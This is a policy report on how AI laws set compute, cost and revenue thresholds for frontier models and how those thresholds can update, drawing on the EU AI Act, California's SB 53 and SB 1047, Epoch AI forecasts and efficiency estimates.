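# Trigger-based and self-updating statutes for frontier AI

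## What trigger-based and self-updating statutes are

Trigger-based and self-updating statutes are laws for technologies that change faster than legislatures can vote. A trigger-based statute creates a legal duty that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a company training an AI model above a stated size. A self-updating statute contains a procedure for changing its own terms, so that an official or a formula can adjust the stated size without a new vote. AI laws often combine the two. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, counted three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union as having statutes on the most capable general-purpose AI models. All four laws rely at least partly on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

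Such laws address a problem older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates this as a tension between knowledge and control, and explains that control becomes harder as groups with an interest in the technology's continuance grow up around it. The article also reviews the decades since 1980 and finds the tension real but far from disabling. Industrial democracies cut pollution and made flying very safe. Regulators had more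 trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI models.

To preserve some control over technology, Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later and, as Genus and Stirling recount, keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on just one. Triggers and updating clauses apply something like this advice to the law itself.

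### Two devices

The first device is the dormant duty, a legal obligation that takes effect only if the technology reaches the point that worried the legislature. The legislature can pass it while the industry is young and the politics are easier.

The threshold that now dominates American AI law, 10^26 operations of training, was set before any model on the market had reached it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on companies building models above that threshold. The most capable models at the time had used half that much computation or less, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so models above the threshold would be unfamiliar. The first to pass it, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The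 reporting duty was not entirely dormant before then, since it also covered companies that showed an intent to build such a model, but no released model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. When California put the same number into a statute later in 2025, models had already passed it, so a duty that had been almost entirely hypothetical in 2023 was now an ordinary one.

The second device is the updating clause, which sets out who may change a statute's threshold or definition, by what procedure and on what grounds. It allows a badly chosen threshold or definition to be corrected, whereas a dormant duty is meant to avoid regulating too early. A statute can have either device without the other, and many older laws contain a threshold but no means of adjusting it.

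### Five working parts

Imagine a statute under which any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety plan. The developer does its own counting, and a ministry may change the number each January. Every law in this field has the same working parts, though drafters sometimes leave one of them vague:

1. the thing measured (here, operations in training);
2. the threshold, meaning the value that matters (10^26);
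3. whoever decides that a model or company has crossed it (the developer);
4. the duty that the crossing switches on (publishing a plan);
5. whoever may move the threshold (the ministry).

A trigger can measure several kinds of thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, sorts them into four groups: properties of the developer, such as its headcount; the money or computation used to build the model; properties of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. The report advises legislatures to start from the purpose of the law. For example, a legislature that wants to spare start-ups should measure company size, while one that fears misuse of a dangerous skill should test for that skill.

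In practice, most frontier AI laws use training compute as their measure. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, and every adjustment takes additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of those operations, not the speed at which they are performed, and is usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips running without a pause would need a little under four months. Companies can estimate the figure before training starts, which lets them prepare. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn a proxy for how dangerous it is, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that rules built on stacked proxies tend to drift away from their purpose.

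The threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. Risk does not jump at 10^26 operations, just as a bank does not become dangerous to the economy on the day its assets reach $250 billion, the line in US banking law that Bommasani and colleagues give as a precedent. Much of the difficulty in this area arises because the ordinary meaning of "frontier model" is relative, while the legal threshold is fixed. In ordinary use, a frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify keep changing. In California law, it is a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and can adapt to many different tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A model that met that definition in 2025 will still meet it when it is obsolete.

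The third part gets less attention than it should. If only the regulated company can tell whether it has crossed the threshold, the law depends on companies coming forward. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left firms to determine whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance," in which firms published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the rule or exempt from it. Outsiders can, at least in principle, rerun a test of a model's abilities, but checking a compute figure may require a way to monitor the machines a developer uses.

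The choice of measure also limits the fourth part, the duty. A company can know a model's training compute before training, but it can get test results only once the model exists and count users only after release. A law triggered by the number of users therefore cannot sensibly require a company to handle its training data in a particular way, because the company would learn of the obligation after training was over.

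### How a threshold moves

The fifth part can, broadly, take five forms. A threshold may never change, or it may change by new statute, by formula, by agency rule, or after an agency advises the legislature. Only a formula changes the threshold without anyone having to act.

Some thresholds are fixed. For example, the US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping duties. The act has no mechanism for adjusting the figure, so inflation subjects smaller and smaller businesses to these duties.

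A fixed threshold and a threshold that moves by new statute are both written as a number with no updating clause, and they differ in whether the legislature later amends that number or leaves it alone. New York amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which at first combined a compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The Center for Data Innovation records that amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test.

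A formula ties the threshold to something that changes without anyone deciding to change it. The closest example is the May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. If better methods later let developers match that performance with a tenth of the compute, the effective threshold would drop to 10^25 operations without a vote or hearing.

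A formula can also raise the threshold as the frontier advances. A threshold of one tenth of the largest training run so far, for example, would keep the regulated group small, whereas the SB 1047 formula would have let it grow. The choice depends on whether the legislature fears a fixed level of ability or the unknown risks of the most advanced models. The final text of SB 1047 dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this reversed the effect over time, because models would have fallen outside the law as computing got cheaper.

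Under the fourth method, an agency changes the number. In the United States this usually means rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, publishes a final rule and then generally waits 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from first notice to final rule at anywhere from several months to several years, although an agency can skip steps for "good cause". The agency also needs a statute that gives it this power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would let a Commerce Department official increase the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

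The EU does this through delegated acts, by which the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplements or amends "non-essential" parts of a law. The Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts* sets out the steps. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have two months, extendable, to examine it, and either can block it by objecting. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The current text of the AI Act's *Article 51*, published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to use delegated acts to amend the Act's 10^25 compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The legislature evidently expected such changes, since *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls the number an "initial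 threshold". Using a delegated act implies that the threshold is "non-essential", which is a little odd because it helps decide who bears the Act's heaviest duties for models.

Agency advice is the weakest form of delegation. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the law's main definitions, and the legislature can ignore its advice. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

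Agencies can act faster than legislatures and usually know more about the subject, but a statute carries more democratic legitimacy, and courts have fewer grounds for striking it down. Legislatures usually compromise by putting a broad definition in the statute and delegating the detailed definition to an agency, which can revise it through regulations.

### Who ends up deciding

These devices may be a partial way around Collingridge's dilemma. A legislature that writes a trigger before the harms appear must still choose what to measure and where to draw the line, with the same limited knowledge that made it hesitate to regulate outright. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the compute thresholds now in force. The other half of the dilemma, entrenchment, can also return. Once a threshold has been in place for a few years, companies on both sides of it have a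 stake in where it sits and will probably lobby whoever has the power to move it.

The rest of this report therefore examines whether a legislature that uses triggers and updating clauses decides for itself when to regulate, or passes that decision to regulators and firms. If it picks something easy to measure, fixes the number and gives nobody else the power to change it, the legislature has made the decision itself and accepts the risk of being wrong. Any element that requires judgment hands part of the decision to someone else. If the trigger is a test of dangerous abilities, whoever designs and runs the test influences the decision. A phrase like "could reasonably be expected" leaves the first judgment to the developer, and a power to amend the threshold "when necessary" lets an agency decide whether a change is necessary, including by doing nothing.

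## Compute and revenue as triggers

A developer can usually check whether a model meets a compute threshold with simple multiplication. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

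Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's 10^26, so the EU presumes that it belongs in its most heavily regulated class, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model. Meta's Llama 3 405B used a similar amount of compute, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission.

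The formula suits models that use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time, so their developers have to adjust the count. Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. They include a worked example with Nvidia's H100 chip running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 16,000 chips would take about 53 days to train the model above.

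The two methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models, and they recommend that developers report both figures. The Commission asks for only one, which must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. This margin hardly matters for most models, but it does for those near the EU threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin.

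### What goes into the total

When compute thresholds first appeared, roughly 99% of a model's training compute went into pretraining, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers later put the share used after pretraining at 10 to 20%, and that many expected it to grow. Leaving out that compute would once have made little difference to the total, but it could now keep a model below a threshold.

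The AI Act counts cumulative compute. Its preamble mentions pretraining, fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data (training data that other models produce). The Commission's guidelines set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute used for safety testing, for generating publicly available synthetic data, and for research that contributed only knowledge, including failed experiments in generating data. They don't address a case Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, in which a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. The 6 × P × D formula would normally leave out the lost work, while a count of chip-hours would normally include it.

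The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The guidelines count the compute used to train the student and to generate any private data the teacher produces for it, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates 1 trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters, which trains on 5 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 operations, and generating the teacher's tokens takes 8 × 10^23. The total of 1.4 × 10^24 is far below the EU line, even though the teacher's own training compute is well above it.

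Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that served as one of V3's teachers. They would count nearly everything a developer spends to produce a finished system, including abandoned experiments. They would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free, as well as work that only reduces risks to society, so that safety work never pushes a model over a threshold. Erben and colleagues prefer to leave out abandoned experiments because, they argue, these advance the field in general more than any one model. That seems reasonable for research, which contributes to many models and is hard to assign to one. The argument is weaker for leaving out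 a teacher model, which contributes much more directly to a particular student.

The developer does all this counting. Under the guidelines, it must estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It reports a figure to two significant digits and describes its method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical mechanism for verifying developers' reports in the EU, the UK or the United States under President Biden's order. Regulators can check indirectly by comparing the two counting methods or looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their stated compute. Cloud companies' usage records would also help, but Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act gives regulators no clear authority to obtain them.

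### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often build on models that someone else trained. The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", broadly the company that puts it on the market, but doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

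For the 3.6 × 10^25 model, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that kept the model the same size would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to reach it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, around 1% of pretraining. A company that crossed the threshold would take on the duties for systemic-risk models, including notification, but under the European Commission's *General FAQ* it would only have to document the changes it made.

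If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. That is less than a third of the threshold that would apply to the example model if its compute were public. Oddly, then, a modifier can become a provider with less compute if the original developer keeps its figure secret.

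SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a fixed number instead. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The two thresholds are nearly equal when the original model took 10^26 operations, but the Commission's is about eleven times higher when it took 10^27.

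The Commission uses a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat small and large models differently. But modest retraining can change a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning with about 2% of a small model's original compute raised its score on a standard test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%. A company that achieved a similar gain in a dangerous skill this way would stay far below the one-third threshold. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are also not binding, and compute may not remain the only consideration. A later Commission FAQ, as described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*,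 also refers to who has operational control of the resulting system.

### Why legislators chose compute, and what it misses

Compute became the usual trigger largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate a training run's total compute in advance, and an outsider can later check it against hardware records. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold keeps universities and small companies out of the law's reach without a separate exemption. Compute also tracks ability on average. In a comparison of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs were clearly associated with fewer errors in predicting text.

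Compute is less closely related to individual skills than to overall performance. This is a problem for legislators because they worry about particular skills, such as helping to make a biological weapon. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an example from the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Nobody could have predicted that number from the smooth curve of overall performance. The article concludes that a compute threshold should work as a filter that leads to closer examination of a model, and that the law should include a way to update the threshold.

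Training compute also excludes the computation a model does after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time. A few months later, OpenAI's much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it unlikely that o3-mini had crossed the 10^26 threshold. They also point out that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models together, and that such a group is not necessarily safer than one large model above the threshold.

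The formula also ignores data quality, because it counts tokens regardless of their content. Developers once needed models with about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on one mathematics test. Erben and colleagues report that models with 125 million parameters, trained on carefully made synthetic data, have reached 63% on the same test. A low compute total is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a specific skill. The result doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because these small models lack the broad reasoning ability of large ones.

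### Measuring the developer instead

A law can avoid some of these problems by measuring money. Training cost closely tracks compute, but the two can differ. Casper and colleagues observe that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive and takes none. Cost can be easier to audit when a developer buys outside services, because there is an invoice even if nobody knows how many operations the supplier performed.

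Revenue is even easier to measure, since companies already record it. It is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models while earning almost nothing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the trigger on research and development spending. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue more broadly that frontier AI law should regulate companies rather than individual models, as much of American financial regulation does. One reason is that the list of companies able to spend such sums changes slowly, so the threshold would need fewer updates, and legislators without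 technical training could follow the changes.

Their other main reason is that many risks don't come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A duty attached to a single model above a threshold would not cover all of these risks.

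The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published a few weeks earlier, was more sceptical. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues judged that generic thresholds based on a developer's characteristics were generally undesirable in the current AI industry. They considered compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, though best combined with others. Company size can mislead, since a revenue test alone would cover a supermarket chain that trains a modest model for its own use but miss a laboratory with no product.

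A test based on AI spending handles both of those cases, so the objection is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's version than against a revenue test. But someone must decide which projects count as advanced AI research, and the sample definition depends partly on whether a developer aims at reasoning comparable to a typical human's. A company near $1 billion would have as much reason to classify its spending creatively as a company near 10^26 operations has to classify its compute creatively. A small developer that cheaply distils a powerful model could also escape under either approach.

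### Combining the tests

Most of the American proposals use more than one measure, and their coverage depends heavily on whether the drafters join the measures with "and" or "or". The final version of SB 1047 joined its compute and cost tests with "and", so it did not cover a model that fell short on either. California's current law has two tiers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and one that also has annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties. A laboratory that trained such a model but had no product would be in the lighter tier, however capable the model.

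Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger the law. A developer could then no longer escape the law by replacing computation with paid human work, or the reverse, and each test could catch errors or fraud in the other. The law would also apply more widely, which may be why legislatures worried about start-ups have tended to require developers to meet more than one threshold.

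Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which a model's compute brings its developer under the law, but the duties extend to all of the developer's risky activities. A developer whose largest model crossed the compute threshold could then also have duties covering the small models it distils from that model.

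## How a fixed compute line goes out of date, and lines that move by formula

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways, even if the law defines training compute carefully. Training runs keep getting larger, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models comes to cover ordinary ones. Developers also learn to build more capable models with the same amount of compute, so models that the legislature would have wanted to cover can stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would remove ordinary models but leave out more of the capable ones, and lowering it would cover more capable models but also more ordinary ones.

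### More models above the line

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, uses the same fivefold figure. It calculates that the largest models would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's if the trend continued until 2030.

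Developers publish so little that it is hard to count the models above a given threshold. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, runs to about the middle of 2025 and has 33 entries. Epoch rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute it knew. Eight entries have no compute estimate, and Epoch included them mainly because of their performance and their developers' resources. It also found 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

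Only two models on the list have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 in what Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run.

That small group should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how the year's other models are distributed below that maximum, based on the pattern since 2010, and counts those above the threshold. In the median scenario, about 10 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment in the largest computing cluster levels off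 at $30 billion and 528 if it reaches $1 trillion.

A regulator could face even more models. Epoch counts only models that are notable in some way, such as being highly cited or widely used, and it counts all versions built on one training run, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as a single model.

Kumar and Manning published a similar forecast in 2025. They used mainly Epoch's database of notable models to build scenarios for how future releases would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. Epoch's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 roughly a year sooner, a small difference given the uncertainty. But the two forecasts rely on much of the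 same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

Raising the threshold once doesn't help for long. In Epoch AI's median scenario, models above 10^27 operations appear about a year after models above 10^26, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, and if that scenario is right, the review matters more than the increase.

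The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But a law aimed at a fixed level of ability should cover more models over time. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. So if the threshold was right in 2025, the problem in 2030 is finding enough people to supervise 200 models.

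### How long a margin lasts

A legislature can try to stay ahead by setting the threshold well above any existing model, as President Biden's order did on a small scale. If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of m is

t = log m / log g

If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, it reaches a threshold set ten times above it in about 1.7 years. Changing the threshold by rulemaking is slow, for legal reasons that a later section explains. If an agency starts at once and takes 18 months, the largest run will be 4^1.5 = 8 times bigger by the time the agency finishes. That is about two months before the largest run would reach the old threshold.

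If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, as Epoch currently estimates, it grows 11-fold during an 18-month rulemaking. A tenfold margin lasts only 17 months at that rate, so the new threshold would already be below the frontier on the day it took effect. At sixfold growth, the margin lasts about 15 months and the largest run grows almost 15-fold during the rulemaking.

These calculations assume steady growth, but recent growth has been uneven. In late 2024, headlines said scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people on its release in February 2025, deepened doubts about scaling inside AI companies. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into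 training after pretraining. The analysis predicted that GPT-6 would return to larger runs. The largest known training run also barely grew between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

A growth rate written into a statute can raise the threshold too fast. Suppose that in January 2025 a legislature had set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required it to rise fivefold every January. The threshold would have reached 5 × 10^26 in January 2026, about the size of Grok 4's training run, and would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 in January 2027. Unless some company has trained a much larger model without disclosing it, the law would soon cover no existing models.

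### Capable models below the line

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of academic knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That comparison alone implies that the compute needed for the same score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

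Broader estimates need a way to compare models scored on different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It places model ability and test difficulty on a single scale, so that a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. It then uses this scale to estimate how much less compute newer models need to reach the same ability. Its central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

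*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examines how soon anyone can match an existing model with less compute, which is closer to the legislator's question. It considers only models that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach the same level fell between 16-fold and 60-fold each year.

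For each estimate, the table shows how long it would take before developers could match a model's ability using a tenth of its training compute. If the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, the EU's 10^25 threshold would keep covering new models of equal ability for that long.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 months |
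| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, 80% interval | 2 to 50 times | 7 to 40 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, a developer could match Grok 3 with less than 10^26 operations by about October 2025, and with less than 10^25 by about October 2026. A model trained with less than 10^25 operations would be below every compute threshold now in force. If the compute needed only halves each year, those dates move to 2027 and 2030.

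No single estimate of this rate is reliable. An Epoch AI article reports published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its writer, Anson Ho, who also led the study of test scores, mentions a criticism that one of his own papers may have overestimated the growth rate by as much as nine times. The estimates also share data, since MIRI's calculation uses Epoch's figures for training compute. They all depend on test scores, which developers can raise by preparing a model for the tests.

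The source of the savings is also uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines a combined efficiency gain of roughly 22,000-fold. According to Epoch AI, most of it came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The exact total is uncertain because the researchers ran their experiments at 10^18 operations or below and extrapolated to 10^23. If the pattern holds, a developer working far below the frontier gains less from new methods than the averages suggest, which would make a compute threshold more durable.

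Better data and distillation are less reassuring, since small developers can benefit from both. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Using more compute after training lowers the training compute needed even further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can reason for longer or try many times. An efficiency estimate based on training alone would not fully capture that hundredfold difference.

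### Thresholds tied to an index

Other laws have kept their thresholds up to date by tying them to a statistic. The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them. In 2000 Congress set the main threshold at $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments, starting in 2005, for changes in gross national product. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure each year and has no discretion over the amount. The threshold fell in 2010, after the economy shrank, and had reached $126.4 million by 2025.

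The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the European Commission must adjust the number by delegated act so that it again equals a tenth. The Commission still has to adopt the change, but the law specifies both when it must act and how to calculate the new number. Smaller population changes don't trigger an adjustment, so platforms don't face a new threshold every year.

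Population and national income work well as indexes partly because they change slowly. The merger threshold took two decades to reach about two and a half times its original level. At fivefold yearly growth, the compute used in the largest AI training run grows that much in seven months. It also helps that government statisticians publish both figures and that no single company can do much to change either.

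A US export rule used a formula that companies could influence much more easily. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of model weights (the trained parameters). It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the best of them. Its coverage would therefore have shrunk whenever someone released a better open-weight model, without any government decision.

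The exemption made sense for an export control, since there is little point in guarding a model when foreign buyers can download a better one. But it depended on which models were available, not on whether they were safe. If a company had released an open-weight model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the rule would have lifted controls on weaker closed models with the same ability. Any company able to train a leading open-weight model, including a Chinese company, could have moved the line. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect, so there is no record of how the formula would have worked.

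### A threshold relative to the largest run

The obvious index for a law on frontier models is the size of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning tested a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would meet it from 2025 to 2028. The number stays nearly flat because the threshold rises with the largest run, whereas the number of new models above a fixed threshold increases every year.

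This stability depends on the structure of the industry. Epoch AI uses almost the same measure as an input to its projections, and its median for 2030 is 11 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The number falls to three if only one or two developers can afford the largest runs, and rises to 56 if investment spreads widely. A relative threshold keeps the list short as long as few companies can keep up with the leader, though the regulator would learn from a longer list that competition at the frontier had grown.

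The relative threshold also lets the leading developer exempt some of its rivals' models by training a larger one. Before xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run with a numerical estimate from Epoch AI was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of one tenth would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the earlier models with numerical estimates, only Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have stayed above the threshold, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would all have fallen below it.

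A relative threshold also requires knowing how much compute the largest training run used. Epoch's estimates are too imprecise for this, since an error of a factor of two in the largest run would shift the threshold by the same factor. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that AI companies already know the training compute of each of their models and could publish it right away. A law with a relative threshold would have to compel them to disclose it. The developer with the largest run could gain from understating it, because a lower threshold would keep its smaller rivals regulated, while its own model would be covered either way.

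The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. But it pairs this definition with a fixed compute threshold, and the article on changing that threshold contains no formula for updating it automatically.

### Three thresholds over three years

Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 operations and grows fivefold a year, and three countries each start with a threshold of 10^26. The first country never changes its threshold. The second always sets it at a tenth of the largest run. In the third, an agency reviews the threshold after a year, proposes a tenth of the largest run at that date, and takes 18 months to finish the rule. The last column shows the compute needed to match the original 10^27 model if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

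| Time | Largest run | Fixed | Relative | Updated by rule | Needed to match the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 1 year | 5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2 years | 2.5 × 10^28 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 3 years | 1.25 × 10^29 | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^24 |

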